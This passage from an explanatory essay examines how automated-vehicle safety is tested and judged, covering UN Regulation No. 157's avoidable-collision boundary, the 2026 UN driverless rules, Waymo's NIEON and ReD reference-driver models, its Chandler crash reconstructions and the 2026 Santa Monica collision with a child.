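A fixed boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions makes results comparable. When the researchers added an emergency brake to Autoware and ran it in the same avoidable scenarios, collisions fell from 53 to 3 in 102 runs. Because the scenarios had been classified beforehand, there was no dispute about which crashes the original system could have prevented. A fixed boundary also lets manufacturers calculate in advance what an approval authority will expect, and lets other laboratories repeat the test.

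But passing at selected points says little about the points between them. When the swerving car travelled at 10 km/h, Autoware's results changed with its own speed as follows:

| Autoware's speed | Collisions in 9 runs |
|---|---|
| 14 km/h | 3 |
| 20 km/h | 5 |
| 30 km/h | 0 |
| 40 km/h | 7 |

A tester who had tried only 30 km/h would have passed the system. Even at that speed, the minimum time to collision was never more than 0.17 s, so a tester who recorded it would have seen how close the system came to a collision, which a pass or fail result doesn't show. Repeating the runs also matters, because in 6 of Autoware's 48 scenarios, the three runs included both a collision and a safe drive.

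Manufacturers could also tune a system to the published limit. The cut-in formula assumes that the other car keeps its speed, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. A separate rule requires the system to avoid a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, but not if that car has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. A system tuned to these two rules could therefore perform poorly when a car cuts in and then brakes. An authority can guard against this by choosing some test values itself, and by checking the manufacturer's documentation, as Regulation No. 157 already requires.

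The position of the line is also partly a choice. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, changing the assumed braking in the cut-in formula from 6 to 7 m/s² would move the limit from 11.8 m to 10.6 m. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that other reaction times and braking strengths would shift their boundary too. Experiments can show how well real drivers do, but they can't settle how good a driver an automated car should have to match.

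These objections are strong reasons not to rely only on a fixed line between avoidable and unavoidable collisions. The line still seems worth keeping, because a car that crashes in an avoidable cut-in has a fault, whatever the test leaves out.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving in general

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks amendments to Regulation No. 157, lists supplements up to June 2025. These deal with other matters, such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. However, the UN has chosen a different approach for automated driving in general.

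In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts (compared in Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN Regulation is for countries that approve vehicle models before sale, including Japan and European Union members, and it binds those that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to adopt it.

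The binding text, draft Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the draft would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties objected. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

Both texts require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but manufacturers demonstrate this mainly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. An authority or assessor reviews the argument and the company's safety management, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles on the road. According to the UN meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods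 and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the global text sets no single "bright-line" measure of performance.

Regulation No. 157 covers motorways, where a few formulas can describe many of the dangerous encounters. City driving adds left turns, pedestrians, roundabouts and parked cars, and writing a separate formula for every combination would be unworkable.

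However, the standard also becomes harder to check. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told the US regulator in February that comparing a car with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent evaluates them. This risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers mostly certify their own vehicles and the regulator investigates afterwards. Where an authority must approve a vehicle model before sale, its review is a safeguard only if its staff can recognise a weak argument.

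Proposed guidance for the new rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers decide how to apply the human standard, but they must explain their choice. They may use a reference driver, compare the system's behaviour with that of good drivers, or combine approaches, and the guidance doesn't presume that any option is better. Two companies could therefore judge the same cut-in against different driver standards, and one could use a model it had developed itself, as Waymo has done. An authority would then have to assess both whether the simulated driver was careful enough and whether the vehicle did at least as well.

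## Waymo's comparison with a model of an attentive human driver

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, tests its cars against a model of a human driver that it built, called NIEON (non-impaired with eyes on the conflict). The model represents a sober, alert person who is always looking at the danger when it arises. Nobody drives like that all the time, so NIEON is harder to match than the average driver.

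### From the test track to the simulator

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses the model to help decide whether new software is ready. The tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts. In *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues call this road user the "initiator" and the one who must react the "responder". The labels do not assign legal fault.

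Engineers take scenarios from police crash records, videos of crashes and near-crashes in ordinary cars, Waymo's own driving, and their knowledge of the software and the city. For example, before the company launched in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in suburban Chandler. Double-parked delivery trucks were also more common, so the engineers added a scenario in which a person jumps from the back of a truck into the car's path.

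Staff act out most scenarios on a closed track, with dummies where people would be at risk, and record the scene with a car's sensors. The simulator feeds these recordings to each new version of the software. Engineers can move or speed up the other road user to make a collision harder to avoid. They build scenarios that are too dangerous for the track, such as high-speed crashes, entirely in simulation.

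Waymo scores the software only in simulation, but checks the simulator against the track. Before each launch, it repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with soft dummies, and the simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. Kusano's group also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software. For each group of scenarios, the collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this score, so individual scenarios may be less stable than this suggests.

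To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON in every group of similar scenarios, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. It may still do worse in individual scenarios. If NIEON crashes in 20 of a group's 100 scenarios and the software crashes in 18, the software meets the collision requirement for that group even if NIEON avoided some of those 18.

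Waymo prefers scenarios that are neither easy nor impossible for NIEON. Its engineers vary the model's reaction time, and if the failure rate in a group of scenarios hardly changes, they add more. The tests therefore cluster where a small change flips NIEON's outcome. This is a sensible way to compare two drivers, but it leaves few scenes like the one in Tempe, where comfortable braking would have been enough and the software still failed. Waymo relies on other tests for those. Waymo also does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results, unlike the Michigan results, cannot be converted into a crash rate.

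### Starting the clock at the first surprise

A reaction time needs a starting point, and real traffic often lacks an obvious one. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake, so its brake lights are no emergency. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, start the clock at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. They then mark a second moment, when the evidence leaves no real doubt. In rear-end conflicts, this is when the car ahead is growing in the driver's view by 0.05 radians (about 3°) per second. The time between the two moments is the ramp-up time. From 36 real rear-end crashes and near-crashes, the researchers obtained:

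response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

Suppose a driver is following 20 m behind a car 1.8 m wide, both at 15 m/s, when the car ahead unexpectedly brakes at 7 m/s². The ramp-up time is about 1.0 s, so the driver starts braking after 1.1 s. If the car ahead brakes at only 3.5 m/s², the ramp-up time is 1.7 s and the driver starts braking after 1.4 s. Real drivers also react sooner when the situation is more urgent, and a fixed reaction time like that of the UN's careful driver cannot reproduce this.

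The result depends on human judgement, though, because two people marked the moments by watching video. They discussed any difference of 0.3 s or more. If they place the first surprise 0.3 s later, the formula's braking time moves back by 0.16 s, and a car at 15 m/s travels 2.4 m in those 0.16 s.

Once NIEON responds, its deceleration increases at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². Waymo took both values from human crashes and near-crashes. In the braking example, the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the obstacle is 24 m ahead. If the obstacle appeared all at once, the ramp-up time would be zero, and the rear-end formula would give a response time of 0.63 s. NIEON would need about 25 m in total to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at 4.2 m/s.

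Waymo also simulates the model braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and uses the best of the three outcomes. A person has to choose without knowing which will work, so this makes NIEON harder to outperform.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who its client was, reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and vehicle data. Of these, 72 involved a suitable vehicle on a road where Waymo's software could drive. The researchers replaced one driver at a time with the software, which gave 91 simulations.

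When the software replaced the initiator, it avoided all 52 crashes. Many of these conflicts never arise if the software keeps to its lane and obeys the signals, which makes the result less impressive. When it replaced the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes. In three of the remaining seven, another vehicle struck it from behind, and in the other four it collided at an intersection. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) summarises this as avoiding or mitigating every crash except those in which the car was struck from behind.

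In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added NIEON to the comparison in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. The software had avoided 20 of the responder crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, so they compared it with NIEON in the 16 cases that needed one.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, all cases | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on cases | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
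| Intersection cases | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The difference in collisions comes from only two crashes. If the two drivers were equally good, the software would still do better in both one time in four. The injury figures are stronger evidence, because the software had the lower risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they largely test the same skill. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. SAE International, the engineering society, listed the comparison for publication in April 2026 as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, with the same injury figures.

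### One version of each crash

The researchers used a single reconstruction of each crash, although the quality of the records varied. They had earlier repeated the simulations five times and found no notable change in injury risk, but every repeat used the same reconstructions.

Suppose a reconstruction has a turning car block the road when NIEON is 26 m away and travelling at 15 m/s. NIEON needs 25 m to stop, so it avoids a collision. If the other driver actually turned a tenth of a second later, NIEON would be 1.5 m closer and would hit the car at about 3 m/s. Photographs and witness statements are seldom precise enough to rule out a timing error that small.

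Simulating a hundred plausible versions of each crash would show what share each driver avoids. Their results differ by only two crashes, so the gap could grow or disappear. Scanlon and colleagues suggest reconstructions of this kind as an improvement. They also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so a vehicle that swerved clear in the simulation might have hit another car on the real road. The lack of variation is less of a problem in Waymo's regular collision tests, which vary speeds and timing.

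### A child between two stopped cars

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove on with no one inside. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and quickly crossed the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

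According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The differences behind these speeds were small. If the car braked the way NIEON does, it took 4.1 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph and would have needed about 40 cm more to stop. Waymo's modeled attentive driver would have started braking roughly 2 m later, or a quarter of a second at 17 mph, which is enough to account for the whole difference between impact speeds of 6 and 14 mph. The child had come from the car's left and was nearly past its right side, so she might have got clear if the car had arrived slightly later.

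### Would a careful driver have been going slower?

NIEON starts at the Waymo car's speed when the conflict begins, so a Waymo car that approaches too fast is compared with an attentive human who approaches just as fast. In one of the Chandler crashes, NIEON's impact was more severe than the original one because NIEON started at the Waymo car's speed, which was the speed limit, and the original driver had been going slightly slower.

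The effect could be large in Santa Monica. Waymo's statement did not include the reaction time or distance used for the 14 mph estimate. If the model responded after 0.63 s and braked as in the Chandler study, the car would have been about 6.9 m from the point of contact when the child appeared. The table shows the outcomes for the same modeled driver at lower initial speeds.

| Speed when the child appears | Result |
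|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits her at 14 mph |
| 16 mph | hits her at 11.6 mph |
| 15 mph | hits her at 8.7 mph |
| 14 mph | hits her at 4.2 mph |
| 13 mph | stops 46 cm short |

An attentive human driving at 14 mph would have hit the child at a lower speed than the Waymo car did, and at 13 mph would not have hit her at all. The Waymo car would probably have stopped in time if it had been traveling at 15 mph, because it would have needed 3.6 m to stop and had at least 4.1 m, the distance over which it actually braked.

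The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Although the car was well below the limit, a careful driver passing a line of stopped cars at school drop-off time might have kept to 13 or 15 mph. Kusano and Scanlon's group define surprise relative to what is normal in the traffic environment where the conflict occurs. A child stepping into the road outside a school at 8:30 a.m. is not very surprising, and a driver who expects it can slow down before any child is visible.

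The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car used appropriate caution, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause as of its preliminary account of 3 March.

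### A reference driver that can slow down early

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD, for Reference Driver. ReD is based on research with Delft University of Technology, which Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) published as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver predicts several paths for the other vehicle, at first mainly ones that follow the rules of the road, and keeps checking its own plan against them. As the plan looks worse, surprise builds up, and once that surprise passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan to brake, steer or do both.

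The simulation produces the reaction time, so nobody has to mark moments in a video, and Waymo could run ReD on thousands of scenarios. Unlike NIEON, ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether.

Schumann's group compared the model with human data in three situations: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, and a car pulls out at an intersection without yielding. They adjusted the settings by hand to fit the first two, then kept them for the third. The model closely reproduced human behaviour in all three, and the third result is the best evidence that it can generalise. But all three are conflicts between vehicles, and the researchers programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each. The results don't show how well the model represents a driver passing stopped cars that might hide a child. To test the Santa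 Monica case properly, Waymo would have to put ReD in control well before the child appeared and let it set the speed. Outside researchers could try something similar, since Waymo offers the research code for non-commercial use.

### Who sets the pass mark?

Waymo chooses the scenarios, the reference driver and that driver's settings. Raising the constant of 0.63 s in the response formula would make NIEON respond later and the test easier to pass. In the Santa Monica calculation, reacting 0.1 s sooner would reduce the modeled driver's impact speed from 14 to 11.5 mph, and reacting 0.1 s later would raise it to nearly 16 mph. Attentive drivers' reaction times differ by at least this much, so a single estimate of impact speed looks more certain than it is.

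Some of Waymo's choices make the test harder for its own cars. According to Kusano and colleagues, the company uses a faster NIEON for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, and tightens its targets over time. The simulator also gives every software module a delay that the module exceeds only 5% of the time on the road. These choices are reasons to take the results seriously, but an outsider can't easily check how much the results depend on which scenarios Waymo chose. An independent laboratory could learn more about this by choosing the scenarios itself and running them on Waymo's software.

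### A good average and a bad scenario

Crash rates on public roads avoid several of these problems because they reflect both how fast the cars approach a hazard and how they brake, and they don't require a reference driver. Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that, compared with human benchmarks, its cars have fewer crashes that cause injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments.

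The published record now covers 170 million miles, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 95 injury crashes at the US average of about one crash per half million miles, 28% of them with injuries according to Scanlon and colleagues. That is enough to show a large difference in the average clearly. The crash rate on city streets may differ from the national average, so the size of the difference depends on the human benchmark. Still, the mileage record is much stronger evidence about overall safety than 16 reconstructed conflicts.

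A low overall crash rate can hide a weakness in a rare scenario. Suppose human drivers would have had 95 injury crashes and the driverless cars had 30, three of them with children who ran out from between stopped cars. If careful humans would have had one such crash, the driverless cars would have three times as many crashes in that scenario and still have 68% fewer injury crashes overall. Those three crashes would not prove a weakness, because a driver expected to have one would have three or more by chance about one time in twelve. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records show only two contacts between a Waymo vehicle and a child up to the Santa Monica crash. That is far too few to compare with a human rate.

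Some failures do not show up in crash rates. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of school bus safety rules. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Waymo had issued a software recall in December 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. Waymo listed no collisions in its recall filing, but whether passing a stopped school bus leads to a collision depends largely on whether a child steps out at that moment.
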